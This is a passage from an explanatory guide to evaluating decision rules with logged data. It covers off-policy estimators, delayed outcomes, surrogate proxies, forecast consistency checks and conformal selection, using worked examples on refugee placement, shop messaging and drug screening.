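All three estimators depend on conditions that the funder can't fully check from the log. A larger example shows what happens when each condition fails. Suppose the log has 100 rounds with strong shortlists, where either proposal succeeds 60% of the time, and 100 with weak shortlists, where either succeeds 20% of the time. The lottery had an 80% chance of picking A in the strong rounds and a 20% chance in the weak ones. The new rule always picks A, so its true success rate is 40%.

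On average, A won 80 strong rounds, with 48 successes, and 20 weak rounds, with 4 successes. The correct weights are 1.25 for strong rounds and 5 for weak rounds, which give the right answer of (48 × 1.25 + 4 × 5) ÷ 200 = 0.4.

| Situation | Weighted | Self-normalised | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | 40% | 40% | 40%, even with bad forecasts |
| Analyst wrongly assumes a propensity of 50% in every round | 52% | 52% | 40% with correct forecasts, 52% if the forecast is the same for every round |
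| Officials chose after seeing each shortlist's strength, and nobody recorded it | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Lottery never funded A in weak rounds | 30% | 60% | Depends on the forecasts for weak rounds |

The first condition is that the funder knows the propensities or can estimate them well. Doubly robust estimation offers some protection, because it needs only the propensities or the forecasts to be correct. But the way the propensities are estimated can change the answer a lot. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many more refugees in the United States would find work if an algorithm chose where they lived. In one version of the analysis, the doubly robust estimate of the gain is 11.3 percentage points when the propensities are the overall shares of refugees sent to each place, and 19.7 points when a model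 estimates them from each refugee's characteristics.

The second condition is that the log contains every cause that influenced both the choice and the outcome. If officials favoured A in strong rounds and nobody recorded the strength, the funder sees only that A won half the rounds and that 52% of those projects succeeded. The estimated propensities and the forecasts are both wrong in the same way, so doubly robust estimation does not correct the error. A lottery with recorded probabilities avoids the problem, because weights based on those probabilities already account for whatever determined them.

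Without a lottery, the analyst has to argue that the recorded characteristics are enough to make selected and unselected cases comparable. Qiu, Kuang and colleagues (2026) do this in *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?*, which estimates the effect of late food deliveries on Uber customers' later orders. They assume that delays are as good as random among orders with the same recorded characteristics, such as time of day and basket size. They then choose propensities so that delayed and punctual orders match on those characteristics after weighting, but the weighting can't balance unrecorded characteristics.

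The third condition, overlap, is that the old rule had some chance of making every choice the new rule would make. If A never won a weak round, plain weighting counts all 100 weak rounds as failures, and self-normalising treats them as if they were strong. The true rate could be from 30% to 80%, depending on how A would have done in the weak rounds. A warning sign is that the weights add up to about 100 instead of about 200, the number of rounds.

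Most selection processes fail this condition completely. A funder that always takes the five highest scores gives every other proposal a propensity of 0. It can fix this for future decisions by making a small share of them at random, like the lender with its random audit. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (Yuan, 2026) simulates a system that divides 10% of its probability equally among all options and records the exact propensity of each choice. With five options, each has at least a 2% chance, so no weight can exceed 50.

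The estimators also assume that one case's outcome doesn't depend on the choices made in other cases. A rule that sent every refugee with the same skills to the same town could make them compete for the same jobs, and this effect wouldn't show up in records of past placements that spread such refugees across many towns.

### How precise the estimate is

A log can meet every condition and still be too small. Suppose an online shop sends each of 10,000 customers one of five messages, all equally likely, and 20% of the customers buy something. A new rule that chooses a message for each customer will agree with the log about one time in five, which leaves about 2,000 useful outcomes. If 20% of these customers buy too, the standard error, or typical chance error, of the self-normalised estimate is:

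√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 2,000) = 0.0089, or about 0.9 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.8 points in each direction, so the shop can't distinguish a one-point gain from no gain. Plain weighting has a slightly larger standard error, 0.98 points, because the number of matches also varies by chance. If a model explains a tenth of the variance in purchases, doubly robust estimation lowers the standard error only from 0.89 to 0.86 points.

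The comparison with the random messages is a little more precise, with a standard error of 0.8 points, because the 2,000 matched customers are in both averages and some of the error cancels. Even so, if the new rule raises sales from 20% to 21%, the shop has only about a one in four chance of a statistically significant result. It would need a log of about 50,000 customers to raise that chance to 80%.

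More options make the problem worse. With 50 messages instead of five, only about 200 customers match and the standard error is 2.8 points. A series of decisions is even harder to evaluate because the new rule has to match every one of them. After three choices among five options, only about 80 of 10,000 histories match. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by asking only what would happen if delays became slightly more or less common.

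A narrow interval can miss the true value, so it isn't necessarily a sign of a better method. Lee and colleagues used about 10,000 logged displays from a fashion website with about 80 items to estimate the click rate of a different display rule, whose true rate was known to be 0.420%. An estimate based only on a model's forecasts had a 95% interval of 0.438% to 0.474%, which misses the true rate. The weighted and doubly robust intervals contained it, but they were about 0.8 percentage points wide, nearly twice the click rate.

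The shop also needs to compare the new rule with sending everyone the single best message, not only with sending random messages. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, a rule that chose a message for each user beat random choice by 11.6%, although no message suited some users better than others. The rule had only learned which messages worked best overall, so sending everyone the best one would have done at least as well.

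### Picking the best of many rules

The shop will probably test more than one rule. Suppose it tests 100 rules, each of which would lead 20% of customers to buy. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest will be about 22%, for the same reason that the funder's top-scoring proposal was overrated. A program that builds a rule by finding the best message for each type of customer in effect compares far more than 100 rules, so the estimate for the rule it chooses can be too high by much more.

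Rules with few matches are especially likely to rank first by luck. In *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025) therefore choose the rule with the highest lower confidence bound, a value that the true success rate is unlikely to fall below. Suppose one rule has a success rate of 30% in 50 matches and another has 24% in 2,000. Their one-sided 95% lower bounds are about 19% and 22%, so the shop should pick the second rule. This method makes a rule with few matches less likely to win because of a lucky estimate, but it can also reject a better rule because the log contains too little evidence about it.

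*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) points out that a bound for one rule fixed in advance isn't valid for a rule picked from many. With 100 rules, about five of the 95% bounds would be too high by chance. To keep the chance of any error below 5%, the shop can allow each bound a one in 2,000 chance of error instead of one in 20. The bounds for its two rules then fall to about 9% and 21%, so the second rule still looks better than the random messages. This correction usually becomes impractical when a computer searches an unlimited set of rules.

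Splitting the log serves the same purpose as giving the funder's winners a second, independent mark. The shop chooses a rule using one half of the log and estimates that rule's success rate on the other half. The estimate is less precise because the second half contains only about 1,000 matches, which raises the standard error to 1.3 points. Splitting the log also doesn't improve the chosen rule. If all 100 rules are equally good, the second half will show that the chosen one is no better than the others.

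The split works for weighted and doubly robust estimates if the conditions hold, but it doesn't fix estimates that rely only on a model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example that can be adapted to a drug. Suppose the drug's benefit rises steadily with the dose up to 99% of the maximum, then drops to zero at the maximum. A straight line fits almost all of the data well but predicts the most benefit at the maximum dose, where there is none. Fitting a second line to fresh data gives the same wrong answer, however much data there is.

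Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers from the past decade in the journal *Management Science* that used data to design a better decision rule and estimated how much it would help. All but two relied on model forecasts for the estimate. To test this approach, they simulated refugee placements in which no way of matching people to places could raise employment. The method used in an influential 2018 study of refugee placement still produced estimated gains of around 60%, similar to those in published work.

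The simulation shows that the method can show a gain where none exists, but it does not establish that the 2018 gain was false. After receiving the critique, Bansak and colleagues checked their 2018 US results with weighting. The original model predicted that employment would rise by 13.2 percentage points from 33.7%. On the same data, the doubly robust estimate was 9.6 points, with a 95% interval from −4.5 to 23.6. Across ten versions of the analysis, the weighted and doubly robust estimates ranged from 1.6 to 20.7 points. They conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original result, but the intervals are too wide to support that conclusion. Every estimate was positive, but the estimates are not independent because they mostly reuse the same placements.

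Choosing a rule that is easier to test can give clearer answers from the same log. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, look for rules that perform well and are likely to pass a significance test. Suppose the shop's new rule gains 5 points for half of its customers and 0.2 points for the rest. Used for everyone, it gains 2.6 points on average, with a standard error of about 0.8. Changing the messages for the second half, who hardly benefit, mostly adds noise to this estimate. If the shop keeps those messages random, the average gain falls only to 2.5 points, while the standard error falls to about 0.6.

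### Trying the winner in practice

A live trial randomly assigns new cases to the old rule or the new one. If the shop splits 10,000 new customers evenly, the standard error of the difference is 0.8 points with either five or 50 options. The standard error from the log is also 0.8 points with five options, but it rises to 2.8 with 50. A trial of 1,000 customers has a standard error of 2.5 points, which is small enough to detect a disastrous rule but too large to confirm a one-point gain.

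A trial's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on old propensities, overlap or complete records. It also shows whether staff follow the new rule and whether the rule works under current conditions. Logs are still useful for deciding what to try. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) uses them to plan live experiments, and Lee and colleagues use them to screen out bad options before a live test.

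Refugee placement now has such a trial. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,000 cases in Switzerland, each a family or a single person. For each case, officials received a canton recommended either by an algorithm or by a random draw that imitated the existing procedure, and they didn't know which. The algorithm raised the share of months in work over three years by 2.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.05 to 4.33), from 22.3%.

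The 2018 study used a model to predict that employment in Switzerland would rise by 11 percentage points by the end of the third year. On the closest measure, the trial found a rise of 4.6 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 8.5. The winner's curse can't explain the whole difference, because the rule in the trial used less information about each person and had to keep nationalities balanced across cantons and place people as they arrived.

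A prediction for the rule actually used did better, at least for people placed in 2022 and 2023. The model predicted a gain of 3.0 points in months worked and the trial found 3.9, though the interval of 1.1 to 6.7 is also consistent with many other predictions. For people placed in 2020 and 2021, the model also predicted a gain, but the trial found none distinguishable from zero. Bansak and colleagues attribute this to the pandemic, which changed the job market after the period covered by the original training data. They hadn't planned to compare the years, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the overall gain.

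## Judging choices while outcomes are still arriving

Researchers in the Swiss refugee trial followed people's employment for three years. Most organisations have to choose again much sooner, when they know only some of the outcomes of their earlier choices.

Suppose the online shop sends a message to 1,000 customers on the same day. Eventually 20% of them will buy something, and the delays before they buy follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 days. The share of these purchases that has arrived after t days is:

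share arrived = 1 − e^(−t ÷ mean delay)

After 7 days the share is 50.3%, so only 10.1% of the customers have bought anything.

### Two ways to miscount

If the shop counts everyone else as a failure, it will estimate the message's success rate at 10.1%, about half the true figure. Counted the same way, a message sent 20 days ago with the same eventual rate would show 17.3%, so the shop would prefer it only because it is older.

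Epidemiologists make this mistake when they divide the deaths so far by the cases so far. Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues (2015), in *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks*, give the example of an epidemic that doubles every two weeks, with three weeks between the report of a case and the report of a death. Many cases are too recent for any resulting deaths to have been reported, so the crude fatality rate is too low by a factor of about 2.8. A funder whose programme is growing fast will underestimate its success rate for the same reason.

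The other common mistake is to drop the unresolved cases. The shop can't do this, because it never learns that a customer won't buy, so only the buyers would remain. A funder can, because it eventually learns which projects failed as well as which succeeded. Suppose 20% of projects succeed, after 10 months on average, and the rest take 30 months on average to fail because the teams keep trying. If both delays are exponential, 10.1% of the projects have succeeded after 7 months and 16.6% have failed, so 38% of the resolved projects are successes. If failing teams give up after 3 months on average, only 12% of the resolved projects are successes. Dropping unresolved projects gives the right success rate only if successes and failures take equally long to appear.

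*A novel comprehensive metric to assess effectiveness of COVID-19 testing* compared deaths as a share of resolved cases with deaths as a share of all cases in 157 countries. The first ratio was between one and two times the second in 68.5% of countries. In some of the others it was far higher, which could happen where the authorities were slow to record recoveries.

Lipsitch and colleagues' simplest remedy is to use only cases old enough for the outcome to have appeared, although this may leave very few cases early on. The shop can also compare its messages at the same age, for example by counting purchases in the first 7 days after sending each one. That comparison is fair if customers respond equally fast to every message.

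### Correcting for outcomes that aren't due yet

If the shop knows how long purchases take, it can estimate the eventual rate early. On average, the observed rate is the eventual rate times the share of purchases that has arrived, so:

estimated eventual rate = observed rate ÷ share arrived

This gives 10.1% ÷ 0.503, or 20%. If customers received the message on different days, the shop calculates the share for each customer's waiting time and averages it over all customers, including those who haven't bought. The early estimate is less precise. With 1,000 customers, its standard error is 1.9 percentage points, compared with 1.3 once every purchase is in.

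Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues (*Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, 2009) tested this correction on the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong. From data up to 27 March, they estimated that 18.1% of confirmed patients would die (95% interval 10.5% to 28.1%). The final figure was 17.2%. However, they took the average delay of 35.9 days from published research, and researchers can't estimate that delay from a handful of early deaths in a new epidemic.

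The result can depend heavily on the assumed delay. By 1 May 2009, two of 399 confirmed swine flu patients in the United States had died, or 0.5%. Correcting for the delay raised this to 1.23%, but other plausible delays gave rates from 0.81% to 4.48%. In Canada, where fewer of the cases were recent, the same range of delays gave 0.16% to 0.22%. The shop's estimate after a week is similarly sensitive to the delay. The observed 10.1% would imply an eventual rate of 13% if the mean delay were 5 days and 34% if it were 20 days.

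If the shop estimates the delay from the purchases it has seen so far, the estimate will be too short because the slow purchases are still missing. Purchases in the first week took only 3.1 days on average. If the shop used that as the mean delay, it would conclude that 90% of purchases had arrived and estimate an eventual rate of 11%. *Estimating the infection and case fatality ratio for coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* shows the same problem in early data from Wuhan. The average time from hospitalisation to death was 8.6 days in the raw data and 13 days after correction for outcomes that weren't yet known.

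The correction also fails if the options differ in how quickly customers buy. Suppose a new message doesn't persuade anyone new, but makes the same 20% buy after 5 days on average instead of 10. After a week, 15.1% have bought, and a correction based on the old delay turns this into 30%. The shop would wrongly credit the message with a gain of 10 percentage points. It can check its usual delay on last quarter's customers, whose purchases are complete, but it has no such data for a new message.

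### Modelling the delay and the outcome together

Advertisers have the same problem with purchases that follow a click, and customers differ both in how likely they are to buy and in how long they take. In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), Chapelle therefore estimated the two together. The method looks for the values that make the observed data most probable. In its likelihood, each customer contributes one of two factors:

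bought after d days: p × f(d)

hasn't bought after e days: (1 − p) + p × S(e)

Here p is the chance that the customer will ever buy, f(d) is the probability density of a delay of d days, and S(e) is the chance that an eventual buyer takes longer than e days. If delays are exponential with mean m, then f(d) = e^(−d ÷ m) ÷ m and S(e) = e^(−e ÷ m). For a customer who hasn't bought yet, the second factor adds the chance that they never will to the chance that they will later. Multiplying the factors for all customers gives the likelihood. In the full model, p depends on the features of the customer and the ad. After fitting the model, the advertiser keeps the part that predicts p and discards the delay part, as *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains.

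One way to fit such a model is to alternate between two steps. The first calculates the chance that each customer who hasn't bought will still do so:

chance of a later purchase = p × S(e) ÷ (1 − p + p × S(e))

For the shop's customers this is 11% after 7 days. The second step re-estimates p and the delay, counting each of these customers as 11% of a buyer. The program repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

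In *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, Yoshikawa and Imai (2018) fitted their model this way but let the delay distribution take almost any shape, because real delays often rise and fall periodically. Their model predicted purchases better than the exponential model on a real dataset.

A flexible shape can't make up for a short observation period, though. If 20% of customers eventually buy, with a mean delay of 10 days, the first week looks almost the same as if 30% eventually buy, with a mean delay of 17 days. The share of customers who have bought differs by at most 0.4 percentage points that week, too little for the shop to detect with 1,000 customers. After 30 days the difference is about 6 points.

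Medical statisticians call the missing condition sufficient follow-up, and they study it in models where some patients are cured and the rest will eventually relapse or die. According to *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026), data from too short a study can fit several cure rates equally well. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues, 2026) adds that a survival curve can seem to level off even when follow-up is too short, because later relapses or deaths may come after the study ends.

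### Early measures that stand in for the outcome

When outcomes take months or years, a correction for the first week helps little. Organisations then rely on a proxy, an early measure that stands in for the outcome. A subscription service might use how much subscribers read in their first month as a proxy for whether they renew after a year.

The economist Susan Athey and three colleagues developed a method called the surrogate index, which combines several proxies into one forecast. The service first uses data on past customers to estimate how likely a customer with a given early record is to renew. It then runs an experiment, forecasts each new customer's renewal from their early record, and compares the two groups' average forecasts.

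Suppose 60% of past customers who read a lot in their first month renewed, and 30% of the others did. In an experiment, a discount raises the share of heavy readers from 40% to 50%. The forecast renewal rate rises from 42% to 45%, so the service would credit the discount with 3 extra renewals per 100 customers, a year before anyone renews.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this estimate:

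- Unconfoundedness: the customers who get the discount are comparable to those who don't. Random assignment ensures this.
- Surrogacy: among customers with the same early record, the discount makes no further difference to renewal. This fails if some people read a lot while the subscription is cheap and leave when the price goes up.
- Comparability: early records predict renewal as well now as they did for past customers. This fails if a competitor has since opened.

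Surrogacy can fail even if the discount affects renewals only through reading. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that a hidden cause may affect both the proxy and the outcome. For example, people with more free time may both read more and renew more. Getting a busy person to read more doesn't give them free time, so the forecast overstates the gain.

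Early results can also fail to be comparable between groups of users. At the Chinese video company Kuaishou, an AI system edits the instructions for tuning advertising, and a second model scores each edit by forecasting longer-term results from the first day's data. *DMRL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the link between one-day and seven-day results differs substantially between groups of users, so a single formula for everyone mostly reflects the largest groups.

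Companies that run many experiments report that early results usually point in the right direction. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that effects rarely change from positive to negative over time, and that it is often hard to find a better proxy for a long-term outcome than the same outcome measured early. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But chance alone would produce 82% agreement if one experiment in ten led to a launch at each date.

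The exceptions often involve the quality of what people see. Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and similar content for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. A team that judged the change after a month would have made the wrong choice. Sigerson and colleagues also warn that platforms usually end clearly bad experiments early, so there is little long-term evidence about the changes that looked worst. They conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

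A company with many past experiments can look for the proxy whose effects best tracked the effects on the outcome. But if it measures both effects on the same customers, chance differences between the groups affect both measurements. If the treated group happened to contain a larger share of keen customers, both the proxy and the outcome will look better. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, measured this problem with 262 experiments and 69 possible proxies at the online retailer Zalando. Using the same customers to make each decision and to measure its benefit more than doubled the apparent benefit, from 0.249 to 0.562. Splitting the customers into two random halves, one for each purpose, removes this error.

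In Provenzano's data, subtracting the shared luck from the estimates made the ranking of proxies worse. In a simulation modelled on the Zalando experiments, a simple ranking put 82% of pairs in the right order, compared with 64% for the most aggressive correction. Proxies that shared more luck with the outcome also tended to track it better, so the subtraction removed useful information. This may not hold at other companies, because a proxy can be closely related to the outcome across customers and still point to the wrong option.

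### When a proxy picks the worst option

In a surrogate paradox, a proxy is positively correlated with the outcome across people, but choosing options that raise the proxy makes the outcome worse. For example, a shop might send a message promising a huge discount that turns out to be tiny, so many people click on it but few buy. For every message the shop sends, people who click are still more likely to buy than people who don't. Clicks therefore look like a good proxy, but choosing the message with the most clicks would reduce sales.

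Lee and colleagues at the online marketplace Thumbtack simulated this. The options had true success rates spread evenly from 10% to 30%. The proxy was the outcome plus random noise and a bonus for each option, with the largest bonus for the worst option. The proxy and the outcome had a correlation of +0.77 across users, but their averages had a correlation of −1.0 across options. A system that maximised the proxy chose the option with a 10% success rate, compared with 20% for random choice and 30% for the best option.

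They then reversed the bonuses so that the best option got the largest one. The system now found the best option, but the correlation across users was +0.80, almost the same as before. Since this correlation hardly differs between a proxy that leads to the best option and one that leads to the worst, the shop has to compare averages across options to tell them apart.

Even that comparison can come too late. Lee and colleagues produced the paradox in a public dataset on forest types. They gave rare types increasing weight when training a model, then used the model's confidence as the proxy. At a moderate weight, choosing by the proxy was already 27% worse than always choosing the most common type, but the correlation across options was still +0.21 and turned negative only at a higher weight.

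### Five checks before trusting a proxy

Lee and colleagues propose five checks for a system that learns from a fast proxy which message to send to each user:

1. Alignment. Rank the messages by their average proxy and by their average outcome. If the two rankings clearly disagree, reject the proxy.
2. Fit of the tool. Compare the personalised system with sending everyone the best single message, and with a system that learns but ignores differences between users. If a simpler option does as well, use it.
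3. Learnability. Check that the proxy differs between messages, at least for some users, and that the system can learn from it quickly enough.
4. Honest estimates. Use off-policy estimators and intervals that reflect how few logged choices match the new rule.
5. Delay budget. Work out when the outcomes will be able to confirm or refute the choice.

The first check needs outcomes from earlier uses of the same messages, so a proxy can't pass it for completely new messages. Passing all five checks only means a proxy is worth testing live.

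The third check matters because two proxies can look equally good in a log even when a system learns much faster from one of them. Suppose message A succeeds 30% of the time and message B 20%, and both proxies reflect this difference correctly. The shop can observe the first proxy for every customer but the second for only one in ten. The difference reaches twice its standard error after about 150 observations of each message. If 50 customers a day receive each message, that takes 3 days with the first proxy and 30 with the second. But a 60-day log contains 300 observations of each message even for the second proxy, so both proxies lead to message A and the estimated value of the final rule is the same.

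Lee and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation. Two proxies that differed only in how often the system observed them tied exactly on the full log, but the one observed more often had a 50-point lead early in learning. To see the difference offline, they replay the log step by step. The learning system picks a message for each customer and learns from the result only if its pick matches the one in the log. Few records match, so they trust the replay to show which proxy the system learns from faster, but not by how much.

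The evidence is much stronger in cases where the truth was known than in Thumbtack's data, which came from a single test with about five messages.

| Check | Where the truth is known | In Thumbtack's data |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The misleading proxy picks the worst option | A same-day proxy ranks the messages almost opposite to 30-day conversions (correlation about −0.8) |
| Fit of the tool | When users have different best options, personalising doubles the success rate, and the estimate agrees (+104%) | The personalised rule beats random choice, but there seems to be almost nothing to gain from personalising |
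| Learnability | The frequently observed proxy leads early on | The same pattern appears, but the intervals overlap |

With five messages, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of −0.8 or lower about 7% of the time. A correlation that low is a good reason to distrust the same-day proxy, but weak evidence that using it does harm.

Thumbtack then ran a new test using the proxy that the checks favoured. As Lee and colleagues had predicted, the old same-day proxy would have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days. The trained system's choices beat random assignment by 43% in one subgroup of users, but this result was exploratory. The test showed no overall business gain. Lee and colleagues attribute this to messages that were too similar for any proxy to help. That is plausible, but hard to distinguish from a proxy that doesn't work. They didn't randomly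 assign users to the old and new proxies, which would have shown whether the checks led to a better choice.

### Checking forecasts before any outcome arrives

Even without outcomes or proxies, forecasts can contradict each other. If the funder's panel gives a project a 60% chance of working within two years and a 50% chance of working within three, at least one forecast must be wrong.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested AI models' forecasts against ten consistency rules. One is that the chances of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%. Another is that the chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, must equal the chance of both. To measure how badly a set of forecasts breaks a rule, they calculate the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against those forecasts. A forecaster who gives each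 major party a 60% chance of winning the US presidency would lose money to such a bettor whoever won.

Models that broke the rules less tended to be more accurate. For the rule about A and B, the size of the violations correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. Chance probably inflated the 0.92 a little, since it is the highest of 40 correlations for individual rules. Combining all ten rules gave correlations between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure of violations. Other individual rules had much weaker correlations. For the rule that the two chances add up to 100%, the correlation was 0.60 on the forecasting-site questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where models that broke it more were, if anything, more accurate.

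Consistency and accuracy are related partly because stronger models are better at both logic and forecasting, so making a forecaster more consistent won't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this by adjusting a model's forecasts to reduce contradictions between them. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but neither their consistency on other rules nor their accuracy reliably improved.

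A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of the ten checks without knowing anything, and someone with a detailed but false theory of the world could pass them all. The funder can use the checks to find forecasts that need another look, but a panel that passes them may still be unable to tell good projects from bad ones. Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Until those questions resolve, the checks can identify forecasters who contradict themselves, but they can't establish which forecasters are right.

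### When to expect a trustworthy reading

An organisation can work out before it starts when the outcomes will be complete enough to use. Silva-Resende and colleagues give a formula for how long to wait until only a chosen share of the eventual events is still missing. For exponential delays it is:

waiting time = mean delay × ln(1 ÷ share still missing)

If the delays between message and purchase are exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 days, the shop has to wait 10 × ln(20), or about 30 days, after the last customer receives a message to have 95% of its purchases. If the delays have the same mean but a longer tail (a Weibull distribution with shape 0.5), the wait is about 45 days.

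Lee and colleagues add up three periods to find when a system that learns from a proxy will have its first trustworthy result:

time to first reading = proxy delay + time to enrol customers + time for outcomes to arrive

Suppose the shop's proxy takes 7 days, and the shop then needs 10,000 customers, who arrive at 500 a day. The first reading is due after 7 + 20 + 30 = 57 days. With twice as many customers a day, it is due after 47 days, but more traffic can't bring it below 37 because the 7-day and 30-day delays stay the same.

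| Day | What the shop has | What it can decide | What should wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | The first proxy results | Whether to stop a message that is broken or draws complaints | Any ranking of the messages |
| 34 | Proxy results for everyone and about 79% of purchases | Which message to favour for now, using corrected rates | Dropping a message for good |
| 57 | At least 95% of each day's eventual purchases | Whether to adopt the new system | Claims about loyalty or repeat purchases |

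The decision on day 34 relies on the delays of earlier customers, so the shop should be able to reverse it. The shop should also keep sending some customers a randomly chosen message until day 57, so that it can still use the outcomes to check whether the proxy was wrong.

A funder whose projects take five years can use second-year results to decide whether a struggling project needs help. It should wait longer before replacing the panel that chose the projects, since the slowest projects may turn out to be the best.

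## Setting a cut-off with a guaranteed error rate

Past outcomes can also show how high a score must be before anyone acts on it. Suppose a drug laboratory has a model that predicts whether a molecule is active against a disease. For each molecule, the lab can accept the model's prediction or run a more expensive test that is always right. Researchers call this selective prediction, because the model makes a prediction only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains.

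### Answering only when confident

Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) notes that abstaining more often can lower the risk but also lowers the coverage. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) interprets selective risk as the chance of a "silent" failure, a wrong answer that the system accepts.

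The lab can measure both on 100 molecules with known outcomes, sorted by the model's confidence:

| Answers the lab accepts | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Error rate in the group just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 most confident | 50% | 2 | 4% | 4% |
| 80 most confident | 80% | 8 | 10% | 20% |
| All 100 | 100% | 20 | 20% | 60% |

A risk-coverage curve plots the selective risk at every possible coverage. To choose a point on it, the lab compares the expected cost of an error with the cost of abstaining. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the lab should accept it when:

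(1 − p) × cost of a mistake < cost of abstaining

If a mistake costs $1,000 and a test costs $300, the lab should accept answers that are more than 70% likely to be right. That means accepting the first 80 answers and testing the other 20 molecules, at a total cost of $14,000. Accepting all 100 would cost $20,000, and accepting only the first 50 to keep the selective risk below 5% would cost $17,000. The best cut-off depends on the risk of the next case rather than the average risk of all the accepted ones.

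Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that this area is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so it includes levels the lab would never use. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which studies abstention in scientific reasoning, also reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the scoring rule in the instructions of AI tests. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the test requires. Answering then gains points on average only if the model's chance of being right is above t. For t = 0.75, the formula gives a penalty of 3 points, but the paper lists 2, which would lower the threshold to about 67%.

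The rule works only if the model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right. The way AI models phrase their answers is a poor guide to that chance. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), answers that expressed doubt were wrong 64.0% of the time, and the others were wrong 40.2% of the time. These figures imply that discarding every answer that expressed doubt would reduce coverage to about 83% but lower the error rate only from about 44% to 40%.

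### Why 90% intervals miss more often among the chosen

An interval that contains the true value in 90% of all cases can contain it much less often in the selected cases. For the funder with 100 proposals and a panel with a reliability of 0.5, a proposal's score plus or minus 1.64 contains its true value 90% of the time. For the top-scoring proposal, the same interval contains the true value a little over 40% of the time, because its score is 1.77 too high on average.

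Selection can also favour cases that are hard to predict. Suppose the lab's 90% intervals miss 2% of familiar molecules and 18% of unusual ones, and the pool contains equal numbers of each. If the lab picks mostly unusual molecules, its intervals will miss nearly 18% of its choices. In a simulation in *CAP* (Bao, Huo and colleagues, 2024), ordinary intervals with a 10% error target missed 20.95% of the selected cases.

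Requiring more confidence may still leave many false positives. In the HIV dataset described earlier, more than 35% of the molecules labeled "active" were inactive even after the required confidence rose from 90% to 99%.

The funder needs an interval that contains the true value at least 90% of the time among the chosen cases, a property called selection-conditional coverage. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, achieve this by comparing each chosen case only with past cases that the same rule would have selected in its place. They then set the width of the interval from the prediction errors in those past cases.

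If the funder had outcomes for 1,000 similar past proposals, about 20 of them would have won by outscoring this year's runner-up. The errors in their scores show how far off winning scores tend to be. A finite 90% interval needs at least nine such cases. With only 100 past proposals, the funder would have about two, and the interval would be infinitely wide.

### Conformal selection step by step

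The lab may need only a list on which most molecules are active, rather than an interval for each molecule. Jin and Candès's conformal selection method can produce such a list from any model's predictions. Suppose the lab has ten new molecules and 99 calibration cases, which are molecules with known outcomes that it didn't use to train the model.

1. The lab defines success and sets an error target before looking at the calibration cases. Here success means that a molecule is active, and the target is that at most 10% of the selected molecules are inactive.
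2. The model makes a prediction for every candidate and every calibration case.
3. For each candidate, the lab counts the calibration cases that were inactive even though the model rated them higher than the candidate. It turns the count into a p-value:

   p-value = (1 + inactive cases with a higher prediction) ÷ (calibration cases + 1)

4. The lab sorts the candidates by p-value, lowest first, and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg rule. This finds the largest number k for which the k-th p-value is no higher than target × k ÷ number of candidates, and the lab selects the first k candidates.

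A candidate has a p-value of 0.08 if seven inactive calibration cases have higher predictions. If the candidate comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. The chance that it is inactive and has one of the eight highest predictions among the inactive ones is therefore at most 8%. Across ten candidates, the lab should expect at most 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 inactive molecules with p-values of 0.08 or lower.

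The Benjamini-Hochberg rule compares this expected number with the length of the list. Suppose the ten p-values are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.15 and five above 0.25.

| Molecules selected | Highest p-value on the list | Inactive molecules expected, at most | Estimated inactive share |
|---|---|---|---|
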